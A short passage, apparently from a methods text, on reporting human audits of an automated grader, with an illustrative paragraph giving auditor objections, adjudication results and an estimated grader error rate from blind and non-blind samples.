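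A report on a human audit should therefore describe the auditors' screen at each stage, including any explanation from the grader and any AI tools. It should give the mix of passes and fails, the number of auditors, the objections to each kind of verdict, and what the adjudicator saw. This need not take much space. For the mixed scheme, a report might read:

Three auditors judged 300 randomly chosen passes, mixed with 300 fails, without seeing the grader's scores or explanations or using AI tools. They objected to 28 of the passes. An adjudicator who saw neither judgment upheld 14 of these objections and found one error among 100 passes the auditors had not objected to. This gives an estimated error rate of 5.6%, plus or minus 3 points. The same auditors saw the verdict on another 700 passes and objected to 4.7% of them, compared with 9.3% in the blind sample.
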